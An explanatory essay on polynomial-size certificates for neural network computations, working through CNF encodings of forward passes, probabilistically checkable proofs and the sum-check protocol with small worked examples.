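# Polynomial-Size Certificates for Neural Network Computations: Can Local-Consistency Encodings Work?

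## What it means to certify a neural network's computation

A certificate is data that lets a checker confirm a claim with less work, or less trust, than the checker would need to establish it alone. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) uses the example of a completed Sudoku grid, which can take painstaking work to produce but only seconds to check. A neural network often performs billions of arithmetic operations to produce an output, and nobody can tell from the output alone whether the arithmetic was done correctly or whether the network would behave as well on other inputs. Complexity theorists, cryptographers and machine learning researchers have studied whether a certificate of manageable size can settle these questions, ideally one made of many small constraints that a checker can test separately.

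### The computation

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called nodes. Each node takes numbers $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$, the activation:

$$y = \sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \cdots + b)$$

A common activation is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU node with weights 2 and −1 and bias −3 turns the inputs 4 and 1 into 8 − 1 − 3 = 4. It turns the inputs 1 and 4 into 0, because the sum is −5. A forward pass computes the layers in order from input to output. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, which are set by training and stay fixed during a forward pass.

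Large language models are transformers, a kind of network that processes a sequence of tokens (usually words or pieces of words). The transformer looks up a list of numbers for each token and adds another list that depends on the token's position. An attention step then mixes information between positions. For each position, it computes one score for that position and one for each earlier position, and a function called softmax converts these scores into positive proportions that sum to one. Those proportions determine how much each position contributes to the mixture. Most transformers follow attention with a block of ordinary nodes like the one above, and stack many such layers. At the end, the transformer uses the list at the last position to compute a score, or logit, for every possible next token. To write text, the model picks a token, appends it to the input and runs again.

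Our running example is a very small transformer. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 networks to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has one attention layer and no MLP layer, represents each token with 32 numbers, and has 8,320 parameters in total. On average, the networks gave the right answer on 99.92% of the 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs.

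### Certificates and checkers

The verifier is the procedure that reads a claim and a certificate, then accepts or rejects the claim. It must be complete and sound. Completeness means that every true claim has a certificate that the verifier accepts. Soundness means that no false claim has such a certificate or, if the verifier makes random choices, that it accepts a false claim only with very small probability. Soundness must hold even when the certificate comes from someone trying to cheat.

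*A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) illustrates this with greatest common divisors. Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, and supplies the integers −1 and 3 as a certificate, also called a witness. Without examining how the program found its answer, the checker confirms that 6 divides both numbers and that −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left side of that equation, so it must divide 6 and cannot be larger than 6.

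Finding a greatest common divisor is easy, so the certificate here saves little work, but it means the user doesn't have to trust the program that found the answer. The developers of LEDA, a software library of algorithms, adopted this design around 1995 and reimplemented their algorithms to produce witnesses. According to *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019), they kept the checkers so simple that their correctness was evident, and nobody discovered an error in any of the graph algorithms during several years of heavy use. A user still has to trust the checker, so the 2013 work proved the checkers correct.

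A certificate is useful only if it is short enough to handle. The usual standard is polynomial size, which means that the certificate's length stays below some fixed power of the problem's size $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Whether a certificate meets this standard depends on what $n$ counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains that for a problem about whole numbers, $n$ is the number of digits and not the number itself. Searching for a factor by trying every smaller number therefore takes exponential time, because each extra binary digit doubles the work.

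The size of a certificate for a neural network can sensibly be measured against at least three quantities: the length of the input, the number of parameters, and the number of arithmetic steps in a forward pass. The choice can affect whether the size counts as polynomial. Testing every possible input to a network of the kind Gross and colleagues trained takes on the order of $v^{k+1}kd$ operations, where $v$ is how many different numbers can appear, $k$ is how many appear at once, and $d$ is the width of the network's vectors. This is polynomial in $v$ if $k$ is fixed at four, but exponential in $k$, since each additional number in the input multiplies the number of cases by $v$, which is 64 in their networks. A polynomial-size certificate can also be very large. For a model with a hundred billion parameters, a certificate as long as the parameter list has linear size and contains a hundred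 billion numbers.

### Finding, checking and ruling out

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no problems by how hard they are to solve and to check. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. For example, given a list of which applicants qualify for which jobs, an algorithm can efficiently decide whether every applicant can get a different job they qualify for, even when the list is long.

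NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have polynomial-size certificates that a verifier can check in polynomial time. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* gives the example of a university with 400 students, 100 dormitory places and a list of pairs who must not both get in. If a colleague proposes 100 names, the checker can quickly compare the 4,950 pairs with the list. Finding such a group from scratch seems much harder, because there are more ways to choose 100 students from 400 than there are atoms in the known universe.

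coNP is the mirror image, and contains the problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. Is this the shortest possible round trip? One shorter trip proves that it is not, but a "yes" has to rule out every competitor. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* recounts how large that difference can be. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units. Anyone with the map data could check the length. Proving that no shorter tour existed took researchers until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer, and the tour itself never changed.

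Every problem in P is also in NP and coNP, since a verifier can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. Whether P equals NP is unknown, but most computer scientists expect that it does not. In November 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. Lance Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this leaves P versus NP open, because the algebraic circuits in the theorem could be much weaker than ordinary ones.

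Most researchers also expect NP and coNP to differ, though that too lacks a proof. If they do differ, some true statements of the "nothing better exists" kind have no short certificate in any polynomial-time proof system. Others can still have one. For example, nobody knows an efficient way to decide whether a number has a factor, other than 1, no larger than some limit, but both answers have short certificates. Such a factor certifies "yes", and a complete list of prime factors, all above the limit, certifies "no".

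### Four claims about one network

"Verifying" a neural network can mean at least four different things, and a certificate for one is usually useless for the others.

An execution claim concerns a single run, for example that this network produced the output 52 when given 17, 52, 8 and 31. Its certificate must establish that every intermediate value follows from earlier values by the network's own rules. The simplest certificate is a trace, the full record of those values. The rule for a ReLU node is that the output is zero if the weighted sum is negative and equals the sum otherwise. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows that one small constraint like this per node is enough to describe the whole network, in a formula whose size is proportional to the network's. Turning such constraints into pure true-or-false conditions takes more work. An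 execution claim does not cover whether 52 is the right answer, so if the network had wrongly produced 31, that output could be certified equally well.

A universal claim concerns every input in a stated set, for instance that the network outputs the largest number on all 16,777,216 inputs. A single failure refutes it, as with the claim about the Swedish tour. The claim is false for a network with the average accuracy that Gross and colleagues report, because such a network errs on 0.08% of the inputs, which is more than 13,000 mistakes. A sound verifier must therefore reject every certificate offered for it. The weaker claim that the network is right on at least 95% of inputs is true, but a proof still has to account for all the inputs in some way. The prospects for certifying universal claims are poor in general. Wurm notes that for ReLU networks, checking that outputs stay within given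 bounds over a whole region of inputs is coNP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in coNP.

An explanation claim describes how the network works. Gross and colleagues found that their networks give more attention to larger numbers and then copy whatever receives the attention. Each step up in a number's size multiplies its share of attention by about 3.4, so the largest number usually dominates what gets copied. A certificate has to prove that the parameters have this structure and that the structure implies something about the network's behaviour. The second part is hard because the explanation never covers everything in the network. Gross and colleagues' proofs assume that whatever it leaves out takes the values most damaging to accuracy.

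A proof that uses the network's division into parts is shorter than one that tests every input. Testing every input takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy. The shorter proof takes about $2^{25}$, roughly four million times fewer, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.31%.

A reasoning claim is about written text. The small network writes none, but suppose a language model gets the same four numbers and writes, "52 is larger than 17. It is also larger than 8 and 31. So 52 is the largest." The certificate must establish that each step follows from the premises and the steps before it. This argument passes, but "52 is the largest because it comes second" would fail even though the answer is correct. We can't tell from either result what happened inside the model, because it could have found the answer by one method and then written a valid argument based on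 a different one.

### Why not just run it again?

An execution claim may not need a certificate if the weights are public and the input is known, because anyone who doubts the output can run the network again. The four-number network doesn't need one, since one pass takes a laptop a fraction of a second. Checking every line of a trace wouldn't even save effort, because it repeats nearly all the arithmetic.

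So an execution claim needs no certificate when the checker can rerun the network and trusts the rerun. The second condition is easy to overlook: running the same faulty program twice gives the same wrong answer twice, which is why LEDA's developers wanted witnesses even for easy problems. Beyond that, a certificate helps in several situations where a rerun is impossible, too expensive or beside the point:

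- The weights are secret. A customer who pays for answers from a company's best model cannot rerun it, and may wonder whether a cheaper model produced the answer.
- The checker has little computing power. A phone cannot repeat a forward pass that took a rack of specialised processors, so the certificate has to be much cheaper to check than the computation was to perform.
- The claim covers many inputs. Rerunning settles one input at a time, and even the four-number network has almost 17 million.
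- Two parties disagree and want to locate the error. If each keeps a trace, they can compare the midpoints, then the midpoint of the half in which the disagreement starts, and so on. A billion steps shrink to one disputed step after about 30 comparisons, and a referee need only recompute that one.
- Somebody found the answer by search. Repeating the run would mean repeating every failed attempt, whereas the certificate contains only the attempt that worked, like the 100 names for the dormitory.

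These situations call for different certificates. If the weights are secret, the proof must hide them. If the checker has little computing power, the proof must be far shorter than the trace. For a dispute over a single step, a trace in an agreed format is enough.

A neural network is defined mathematically over the real numbers, and functions such as softmax produce values with endless decimal expansions that no finite certificate can contain in full. Hardware rounds these values, sometimes differently from one machine to the next, so an exact claim about a network's computation has to specify the rounding as well as the network.

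The other complication is that a transformer has a fixed depth, with the same number of layers however long its input is. With suitably limited precision, a single pass can therefore perform only a class of shallow computations called TC⁰. One pass may be unable to solve a problem that needs a long chain of dependent steps, even when the answer has a short, easily checked certificate.

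## Writing a network's computation as local Boolean constraints

A very simple checker can test a forward pass once the computation is written as Boolean constraints. Every variable is 0 or 1, and every constraint is a clause, which is an OR of variables or negated variables. For example, the clause $(\neg a \lor b)$ rules out only $a=1, b=0$. An AND of clauses is a formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF), and an assignment of zeros and ones satisfies the formula if it makes every clause true.

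The checker can test a clause on three variables by reading only three bits. A local-consistency encoding is a set of small constraints like this, chosen so that they all hold exactly when the trace is correct.

### A table of the whole computation

*The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* (Cook, 1971) showed how to describe any computation by such a formula. The construction starts from a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a tape divided into squares, a head that sits on one square, and a short fixed list of internal states. The current state and the symbol under the head determine what the machine writes, its next state and where the head moves.

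Consider a machine that decides whether a string of bits contains an even number of 1s. It starts in the state "even", moves one square to the right at each step, and switches between "even" and "odd" whenever it reads a 1. It accepts if it reaches a blank square in the state "even". On the input 101, its computation looks like this, with the state in brackets at the head's position:

| Step | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 |
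|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (even) | 0 | 1 | blank |
| 2 | 1 | 0 (odd) | 1 | blank |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 (odd) | blank |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | blank (even) |

The head moves at most one square per step, so each cell depends only on the cell directly above it and that cell's left and right neighbours. In row 3, square 3 contains "1 (odd)" because one step earlier the head was just to its left, reading a 0 in the state "odd".

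The formula comes from the table in four steps:

1. A cell can hold 0, 1 or a blank, and the head can be absent, present in "even" or present in "odd". That makes nine possible contents, and each cell gets one variable for each.
2. Each cell must have exactly one content. One clause requires at least one of the nine variables to be true, and 36 more forbid each pair from being true together.
3. The three cells above can hold 9³ = 729 combinations. Each combination gets a clause $(\neg a \lor \neg b \lor \neg c \lor d)$, which means "if the cells above hold $a$, $b$ and $c$, this cell holds $d$".
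4. Single-variable clauses set the top row to the input, and one last clause requires an accepting state in the bottom row.

In $T$ steps the head cannot get past square $T$, so the table has at most $T^2$ cells and the formula has about $766T^2$ clauses. A machine with more states needs more clauses per cell, but the number per cell doesn't depend on the input's length. Doubling the running time therefore roughly quadruples the formula's size. If the machine takes $n^3$ steps on an input of length $n$, the formula has on the order of $n^6$ clauses, which is large but still polynomial.

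An incorrect table cannot satisfy all these clauses. The clauses fix the top row, and each row then determines the one below it. The first wrong cell therefore violates a clause that connects it to the correct row above.

Cook instead used separate variables for the symbols, the state and the position of the head. To keep the head from being in two places at once, he forbade every pair of positions at every step, which takes about $T^3/2$ clauses. This version is longer but still polynomial.

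Cook had a different purpose from ours. He wanted to show that a fast method for finding satisfying assignments would solve every problem in NP quickly. If we leave part of the top row unspecified, the formula has a satisfying assignment exactly when some way of filling in that part makes the machine accept. The machine is then a verifier, and the missing part is its certificate. Cook used machines that can choose between several moves, which is equivalent.

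Levin, in *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973), arrived at a similar result and listed six problems that are each as hard as any search problem with easily checked solutions. The sixth, which closely resembles the table above, is to fill a grid with whole numbers from 1 to 100, given the numbers on the border and a rule about which numbers may be next to each other horizontally and vertically. Anyone can check a completed grid by comparing neighbouring cells, two at a time. Levin did not explain why he chose 100, but *Levin's Great Discoveries* (2011) suggests that 100 numbers may have been enough to encode a universal Turing machine, one that can run any program.

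Levin also required a way to translate solutions in both directions, which matters for certificates because someone must be able to produce the satisfying assignment, not just know that it exists. This is easy for a computation that has already run, because the assignment is a record of that run.

### From tables to circuits

For a neural network, the table is extremely wasteful. It copies the whole tape at every step although at most one symbol changes, and the head has to travel along the tape to fetch each weight. Even with only ten billion steps, the table would have $10^{20}$ cells. Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues (2012) found that conversions with merely polynomial overhead were too slow for cryptographic proofs about ordinary programs. Their paper, *Fast Reductions from RAMs to Delegatable Succinct Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, converts $T$ steps of a computer with random-access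 memory into a circuit whose size is $T$ multiplied by a factor much smaller than $T$. This factor depends on the processor's design and, only logarithmically, on the amount of memory.

A forward pass is simpler still because it carries out essentially the same multiplications and additions in the same order for every input. We can therefore draw it directly as a circuit of gates, each computing one bit from one or two others.

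The standard way to turn a circuit into clauses comes from Tseitin (1968), in *On the Complexity of Derivation in Propositional Calculus*. It gives every gate's output its own variable and adds a few clauses that force the variable to have the right value. For an AND gate with inputs $a$ and $b$ and output $g$, these are

$$(\neg g \lor a) \land (\neg g \lor b) \land (g \lor \neg a \lor \neg b).$$

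The first two clauses rule out $g=1$ when an input is 0, and the third rules out $g=0$ when both inputs are 1. An OR gate also takes three clauses. An XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its inputs differ, takes four.

The extra variables may look like unnecessary baggage, but they keep the formula short. Take the condition that at least one of $n$ pairs of bits consists of two 1s:

$$(a_1 \land b_1) \lor (a_2 \land b_2) \lor \cdots \lor (a_n \land b_n).$$

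Without new variables, we have to multiply this out into $2^n$ clauses, one for each way of picking one bit from every pair. For 30 pairs that is more than a billion. Tseitin's method uses 30 AND gates and 29 OR gates, so it needs 177 clauses for the gates and one more to require that the final output is 1.

### A network with twelve clauses

The simplest interesting case is a network whose nodes all output 0 or 1. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen et al., 2019) encodes networks of this kind, called binarized networks, whose weights and signals are −1 or 1 but whose other parameters can be ordinary decimals. In one example, a node with three inputs has a bias of −2.0 and four further constants that rescale the sum. After some rearranging, the node outputs 1 when its inputs add up to at least −0.87. Three inputs that are each −1 or 1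 must add up to −3, −1, 1 or 3, so this condition is exactly equivalent to requiring at least two of them to be 1, which involves no decimals.

That node, with its inputs rewritten as 0 or 1, will be the first of three in our example:

- $h_1 = 1$ when at least two of $x_1, x_2, x_3$ are 1
- $h_2 = 1$ when $x_1 - x_2 \geq 1$, which happens only if $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$
- $y = 1$ when $h_1 + h_2 \geq 1$

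On the input (1, 0, 0) the trace is $h_1 = 0$, $h_2 = 1$, $y = 1$. Suppose someone changes both $h_2$ and $y$ to 0 to convince the checker that the output was 0. The table lists all twelve clauses, with a literal that makes each clause true under each of the two traces.

| | Clause | Correct trace | False trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\neg h_1 \lor x_1 \lor x_2$ | $\neg h_1$ | $\neg h_1$ |
| 2 | $\neg h_1 \lor x_1 \lor x_3$ | $\neg h_1$ | $\neg h_1$ |
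| 3 | $\neg h_1 \lor x_2 \lor x_3$ | $\neg h_1$ | $\neg h_1$ |
| 4 | $h_1 \lor \neg x_1 \lor \neg x_2$ | $\neg x_2$ | $\neg x_2$ |
| 5 | $h_1 \lor \neg x_1 \lor \neg x_3$ | $\neg x_3$ | $\neg x_3$ |
| 6 | $h_1 \lor \neg x_2 \lor \neg x_3$ | $\neg x_2$ | $\neg x_2$ |
| 7 | $\neg h_2 \lor x_1$ | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |
| 8 | $\neg h_2 \lor \neg x_2$ | $\neg x_2$ | $\neg x_2$ |
| 9 | $h_2 \lor \neg x_1 \lor x_2$ | $h_2$ | **fails** |
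| 10 | $y \lor \neg h_1$ | $y$ | $\neg h_1$ |
| 11 | $y \lor \neg h_2$ | $y$ | $\neg h_2$ |
| 12 | $\neg y \lor h_1 \lor h_2$ | $h_2$ | $\neg y$ |

Only clause 9 fails. The value of $y$ is wrong, but it follows correctly from the false value of $h_2$, so all the clauses for $y$ hold. A checker that tests one clause at random misses the error 11 times in 12, and one that makes twelve random draws, with repeats allowed, still misses it about 35% of the time.

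If the cheat had left $h_2$ alone and changed only $y$, clause 11 would have failed instead. A cheat can always choose where to put the error, and one place is enough. Without clause 9, the first false assignment would satisfy all the remaining clauses, so each node needs clauses that force it on as well as clauses that force it off.

Six clauses suffice for $h_1$ because three inputs form only three pairs. A node that switches on when at least 100 of its 200 inputs are 1 would need about $10^{59}$ clauses if we listed combinations the same way. Baluta and colleagues instead build a small sorting circuit for each node and give its gates their own variables, as Tseitin did, so their formulas grow in proportion to the size of the network.

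### The formula for one token

Large language models compute with multi-bit numbers, so most of the formula describes arithmetic. Many of these models use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, for each token. We can estimate how many clauses one token needs for a model with 17 billion active parameters, each an 8-bit whole number used in about one multiplication per token.

Binary multiplication works like long multiplication on paper. The circuit multiplies each bit of one number by each bit of the other with an AND gate, which takes 64 gates and produces eight shifted rows. It then adds the rows with 56 adders. Forty-eight of these are full adders, which add three bits using two XOR gates, two AND gates and an OR gate. A full adder's carry is 1 when at least two of its inputs are 1, which is the same function that node $h_1$ computes in the example. The other eight adders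 add only two bits and need one XOR gate and one AND gate. We can allow 32 more full adders for adding the product to a running total.

| Part | Gates | Clauses |
|---|---|---|
| 64 AND gates | 64 | 192 |
| 48 full adders | 240 | 816 |
| 8 half adders | 16 | 56 |
| *8-bit multiplier* | *320* | *1,064* |
| 32 full adders for the running total | 160 | 544 |
| *One multiplication and addition* | *480* | *1,608* |

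Multiplying 1,608 by 17 billion gives about 27 trillion clauses for one token. The certificate has one bit per gate, which comes to about a terabyte, compared with 17 gigabytes for the weights.

This estimate is rough. Since the weights are known, the circuit can skip every row for a zero bit, which might save half the clauses in the multipliers. But the count leaves out negative numbers, softmax, the products that attention computes between positions, and the choice of which parameters to use, all of which would add to it. ReLU adds very little. *Training Neural Networks using SAT solvers* (Sahoo, 2022) implements it by ANDing each bit with the negated sign bit, so that a negative number becomes zero.

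The formula's size is polynomial, and for a fixed number of bits it is proportional to the amount of arithmetic. But checking an output this way takes far more work than rerunning the network. For each multiplication and addition in a rerun, the checker has to test about 1,600 clauses. It could pack the bits into 64-bit words and test 64 similar clauses at once, but that still leaves about 25 tests, and it has to read the terabyte. Storing the clauses is less of a problem, because the same pattern repeats and the checker can generate each clause when it's needed.

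Checking a random sample of clauses doesn't solve the problem, because a false trace may break only one. A checker that tests a million random clauses would then have about one chance in 27 million of finding the broken one. Probabilistically checkable proofs avoid this by rewriting the certificate so that any false claim affects a large part of it.

### Two meanings of local consistency

In constraint solving, "local consistency" means something much weaker than it does in the encodings described so far. A solver looks for values that satisfy a set of constraints, often starting with small parts of the problem. If every value of each variable is compatible with some value of each neighbouring variable, the problem is locally consistent in this sense, even though it may have no solution.

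Two colours are enough to make any two corners of a triangle differ, but the third corner neighbours both, so the whole triangle can't be coloured with neighbouring corners all different. Checking three corners at a time would reveal the problem here, but checking larger parts does not always work. With $k$ colours and $k+1$ points that must all differ, any $k$ of the points can have different colours, but the full set can't.

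Tseitin's paper includes a puzzle equivalent to the triangle, as one case of a family of contradictory formulas. Each formula assigns an unknown bit to every edge of a graph and requires the bits that meet at each corner to add up to an odd number. In a triangle, two edges meet at each corner, so their bits must differ. This requirement can be met at any two corners, but not at all three. Three odd totals have an odd sum, but adding the totals counts every edge twice, so the sum must be even.

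The triangle passes a local test, even though no single colouring works for all of it, because each pair of corners can use a different colouring. A certificate for a network's run gives each variable one value, which every clause that mentions the variable must use. So if all the clauses hold, the trace satisfies the whole formula.

Fixing the inputs and weights also gives the formula exactly one solution. The first gates have known inputs, so their clauses allow only one output for each gate. The next gates then have known inputs too, and so on to the end of the circuit. Baluta and colleagues similarly prove that the input determines all the intermediate values in their encoding of binarized networks. A solver given this formula doesn't have to search, because it can fill in the trace by working forwards from the input.

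This changes when some inputs are free. In the twelve-clause network, suppose $x_1 = 1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are free, and the output is required to be 0. Then $h_1$ and $h_2$ must both be 0. The node $h_1$ can be 0 if $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 0, and $h_2$ can be 0 if $x_2 = 1$. Each node's clauses have a solution, but the two nodes require opposite values of $x_2$, so the whole formula has none. This proves that when $x_1 = 1$, the network outputs 1 for every value of $x_2$ and $x_3$.

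Here a few steps of reasoning give the answer, but for larger networks, questions about free inputs can be as hard as questions about arbitrary formulas. *Computational Math with Neural Networks Is Hard* (Feischl, Grässle and Zehetgruber, 2025) shows how to turn a CNF formula with short clauses into a ReLU network with three hidden layers. The network outputs zero everywhere exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment, so determining whether it ever outputs anything else also determines whether the formula is satisfiable.

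Free weights cause the same problem. Sahoo trained small networks by fixing the inputs and the desired answers and using a solver to search for the weights. The task was to recognise handwritten 3s, and the network had ten hidden nodes and 4-bit weights. With batches of 30 images, the solver had found no solution after 48 hours. Sahoo made progress by setting about 90% of the variables at random before starting the solver, then gradually setting fewer. Given the weights, the solver could have computed every other variable by working forwards through the circuit.

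## Checking a few positions instead of all of them

Probabilistically checkable proofs, or PCPs, make random sampling reliable even when a false trace breaks only one clause. The prover, who supplies the certificate, writes the trace in a longer, highly redundant form. Each of the checker's possible tests reads only a few bits of it, and if the claim is false, more than half of those tests fail, whatever the prover writes.

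### The PCP theorem

*Probabilistic Checking of Proofs* (Arora and Safra, 1998) defines a checker that reads the whole claim, which has length $n$, and tosses some coins. The claim and the tosses determine which bits of the proof it reads. After reading them, it computes further and accepts or rejects. A true claim must have a proof that the checker accepts for every outcome of the coin tosses. If the claim is false, the checker must accept with probability below 1/2, whatever the proof contains.

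The class PCP$(r, q)$ contains the problems for which such a checker needs on the order of $r(n)$ coin tosses and $q(n)$ bits of the proof. An ordinary certificate needs no coins, but the checker reads all of it, so NP is PCP$(0, \text{poly}(n))$. In 1992 Arora and Safra proved that NP is also PCP$(\log n, \log n)$. Soon afterwards Arora, Lund, Motwani, Sudan and Szegedy reduced the number of bits to a constant, which gives the PCP theorem:

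$$\text{NP} = \text{PCP}(\log n, 1)$$

The number of bits the checker reads does not depend on $n$. After twenty independent repetitions, the checker accepts a false claim with probability less than one in a million, regardless of the proof's length.

Because the verifier tosses only $c \log_2 n$ coins, there are only $n^c$ outcomes, and each leads to one test on a small, fixed number of bits. A PCP is therefore still a local-consistency encoding of polynomial size. Unlike Cook's and Tseitin's formulas, it has a gap, meaning that when the claim is false, every assignment violates more than half of the constraints.

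The theorem alone doesn't save any work in checking an execution claim, because it limits how much of the proof the checker reads but allows the checker any polynomial running time, which is enough to rerun the network. Later PCPs also limit the running time. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) uses one in which the checker's time grows with the length of the program and its input, but only with a power of the logarithm of the number of steps.

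The checker must still read the input, which for a network may include billions of weights. Arora and Safra describe how Babai and colleagues avoided this in 1991. They supplied the input in an error-correcting code, so the checker needed to read only a few random positions to check the proof against the whole input.

### Spreading one error over the whole proof

The redundancy comes from encoding the trace as a low-degree polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree at most $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points, so changing one value in the trace changes the polynomial's value at all but at most $d$ points.

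To keep the numbers small, we can calculate modulo 97, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 97. Because 97 is prime, division by any number except zero still works, and the usual facts about polynomials hold.

In the twelve-clause network, the correct values of the three nodes were 0, 1, 1. Suppose a cheat changes the last one to 0. Exactly one polynomial of degree at most 2 takes the correct values at $x = 0, 1, 2$, namely $48x^2 + 50x$. For the false values it is $96x^2 + 2x$. The prover writes down the polynomial's value at all 97 points:

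| $x$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct trace | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 95 | 92 | … |
| False trace | 0 | 1 | 0 | 94 | 89 | 82 | … |

The traces differ in one place out of three, but the polynomials differ at 95 points out of 97.

The checker has no correct copy of the proof to compare against, so it runs two kinds of test. The first samples a few points to check whether the proof is close to a low-degree polynomial, because otherwise a dishonest prover could write arbitrary numbers. The second checks whether that polynomial satisfies the network's constraints, which must also be expressed as polynomials.

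This translation is called arithmetisation. For values of 0 and 1, NOT $a$ becomes $1 - a$, and $a$ AND $b$ becomes $ab$. The clause $(h_2 \lor \neg x_1 \lor x_2)$ fails exactly when

$$(1 - h_2)\,x_1\,(1 - x_2) = 1.$$

Adding up one such product per clause counts the violated clauses. Modulo 97, the sum would be zero for exactly 97 violations, just as it is for none, so the checker multiplies each product by its own random number before adding. Checking whether a trillion clauses all hold then reduces to checking whether one very long sum is zero.

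Arithmetisation also suits neural networks because additions and multiplications of whole numbers are already polynomials. If the arithmetic is done modulo a prime larger than any number in the computation, a single equation can replace the roughly 1,600 clauses for one multiplication and addition. ReLU and softmax are harder to express this way, so proof systems approximate them with polynomials, split the numbers into bits, or have the prover show that each input-output pair appears in a precomputed table.

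### The sum-check protocol

The sum-check protocol of Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan lets a checker verify a very long sum without adding it up. The prover claims a value for the sum of a polynomial over every combination of zeros and ones. The checker then fixes one variable at a time to a random number, and each step replaces the claim with one about a sum half as long.

Take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$ modulo 97. Its values at the four combinations are 0, 1, 1 and 4, so the sum is 6. An honest exchange could go like this:

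1. The prover claims that the sum is 6.
2. The prover leaves $x_1$ open as a variable $X$, sums over $x_2$ only, and sends $f(X,0) + f(X,1) = 4X + 1$. The checker confirms that the values at 0 and 1, which are 1 and 5, add up to 6.
3. The checker picks a random number, say 5, and computes $4 \times 5 + 1 = 21$. The remaining claim is that $f(5,0) + f(5,1) = 21$.
4. The prover sends $f(5, X) = 11X + 5$. The checker confirms that $5 + 16 = 21$.
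5. The checker picks another random number, say 3, and computes $11 \times 3 + 5 = 38$. It then evaluates $f(5,3) = 5 + 3 + 30 = 38$ for itself and accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims 7. The honest message $4X + 1$ would fail at once, because its values add up to 6. The prover has to send a different line, for example $5X + 1$, whose values 1 and 6 do add up to 7. Two different lines meet in at most one point, and these two meet only at $X = 0$. If the checker picks 0, the prover can continue honestly and the checker will accept the false claim.

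If the checker picks 5, the false line gives 26, but the true value is 21. The prover must then lie again, perhaps by sending $16X + 5$ instead of $11X + 5$. If the next challenge is 3, this line gives 53, but the checker calculates $f(5,3) = 38$ and rejects. To be accepted, the prover needs a challenge where the false and true lines agree in at least one of the two rounds. Each round has at most one such value in 97, so the checker accepts the false claim with probability at most 2/97.

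For a general polynomial, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference*, give the bound

$$\frac{\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \cdots + \delta_v}{p},$$

where $p$ is the prime, $v$ is the number of variables and $\delta_j$ is the degree in the $j$th variable. A sum with 40 variables has more than a trillion terms. If the degree in each variable is 2, the exchange takes 40 rounds of three numbers each, and with a prime near $2^{61}$ the chance of error is below one in $10^{16}$.

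The checker still has to evaluate $f$ once at the end. That was easy for a polynomial with three terms, but when $f$ describes a whole layer of a network, evaluating it directly can take as much computation as recomputing the layer.

### Working backwards through the layers

Early results on interactive proofs allowed the prover unlimited computing power. Arora and Safra recount the surprise when Lund and colleagues, and then Shamir, showed that such provers can convince an efficient checker of anything in PSPACE, a class that researchers believe is much larger than NP and coNP. A company running a model has no such prover. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) gives a protocol in which the prover runs in polynomial time and the checker runs in nearly linear time.

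The protocol is for circuits arranged in layers, where each gate adds or multiplies two values from the layer below. Number the layers from the output down, label the gates in each layer with strings of bits, and let $V_i(z)$ be the value of gate $z$ in layer $i$. Extend $V_i$ to a polynomial, so that $z$ can also consist of numbers other than 0 and 1. Then

$$V_i(z) = \sum_{a,b} \Big[ \text{add}_i(z,a,b)\big(V_{i+1}(a) + V_{i+1}(b)\big) + \text{mult}_i(z,a,b)\,V_{i+1}(a)\,V_{i+1}(b) \Big].$$

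Here the functions $\text{add}_i$ and $\text{mult}_i$ describe only the wiring. The first, $\text{add}_i(z,a,b)$, is 1 if gate $z$ adds the outputs of gates $a$ and $b$, and 0 otherwise, and $\text{mult}_i$ does the same for multiplication.

The prover's claim about the output is a claim about $V_0$ at one point. Sum-check reduces it to claims about $V_1$ at two random points, and one further exchange merges those into a claim at a single point. The checker repeats this layer by layer, without seeing the values in between, until it reaches the input, which it knows. The wiring has to be regular enough for the checker to evaluate $\text{add}_i$ and $\text{mult}_i$ quickly. Formally, a program must be able to generate the circuit using only memory on the order of the logarithm of the circuit's size (Jin, 2024).

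Each layer takes a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of its width, so the checker's work grows in proportion to the circuit's depth but only slowly with its width. For a chain of a billion dependent steps, the checker would go through a billion layers and save nothing. A transformer suits this method much better because its depth is fixed. A longer input or larger weight matrices make the circuit wider but add at most a few layers for summing more numbers.

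This advantage also holds for generated text. The model needs a new pass to write each token, but a single pass over the finished text computes the same next-token scores, because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions.

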